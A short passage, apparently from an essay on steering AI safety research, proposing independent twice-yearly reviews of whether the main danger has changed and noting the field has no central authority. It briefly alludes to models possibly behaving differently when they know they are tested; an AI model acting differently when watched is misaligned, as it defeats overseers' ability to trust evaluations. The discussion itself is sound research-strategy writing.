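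A funder could pay a few people with no stake in the answer to review twice a year whether the main danger has changed, and to publish their view. No single number would show such a change, and researchers would disagree about what to make of evidence such as an official's leaked plan to use AI against an election, or a long run of models that behaved well even when they couldn't tell they were being tested. The researchers with the most expertise would often have the most to lose from a change.

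Nobody could order the whole field to change direction. Google DeepMind can redirect its own team and MATS can choose different fellows, but most researchers who publish on safety at machine-learning conferences have no known link to a safety organisation or funder.
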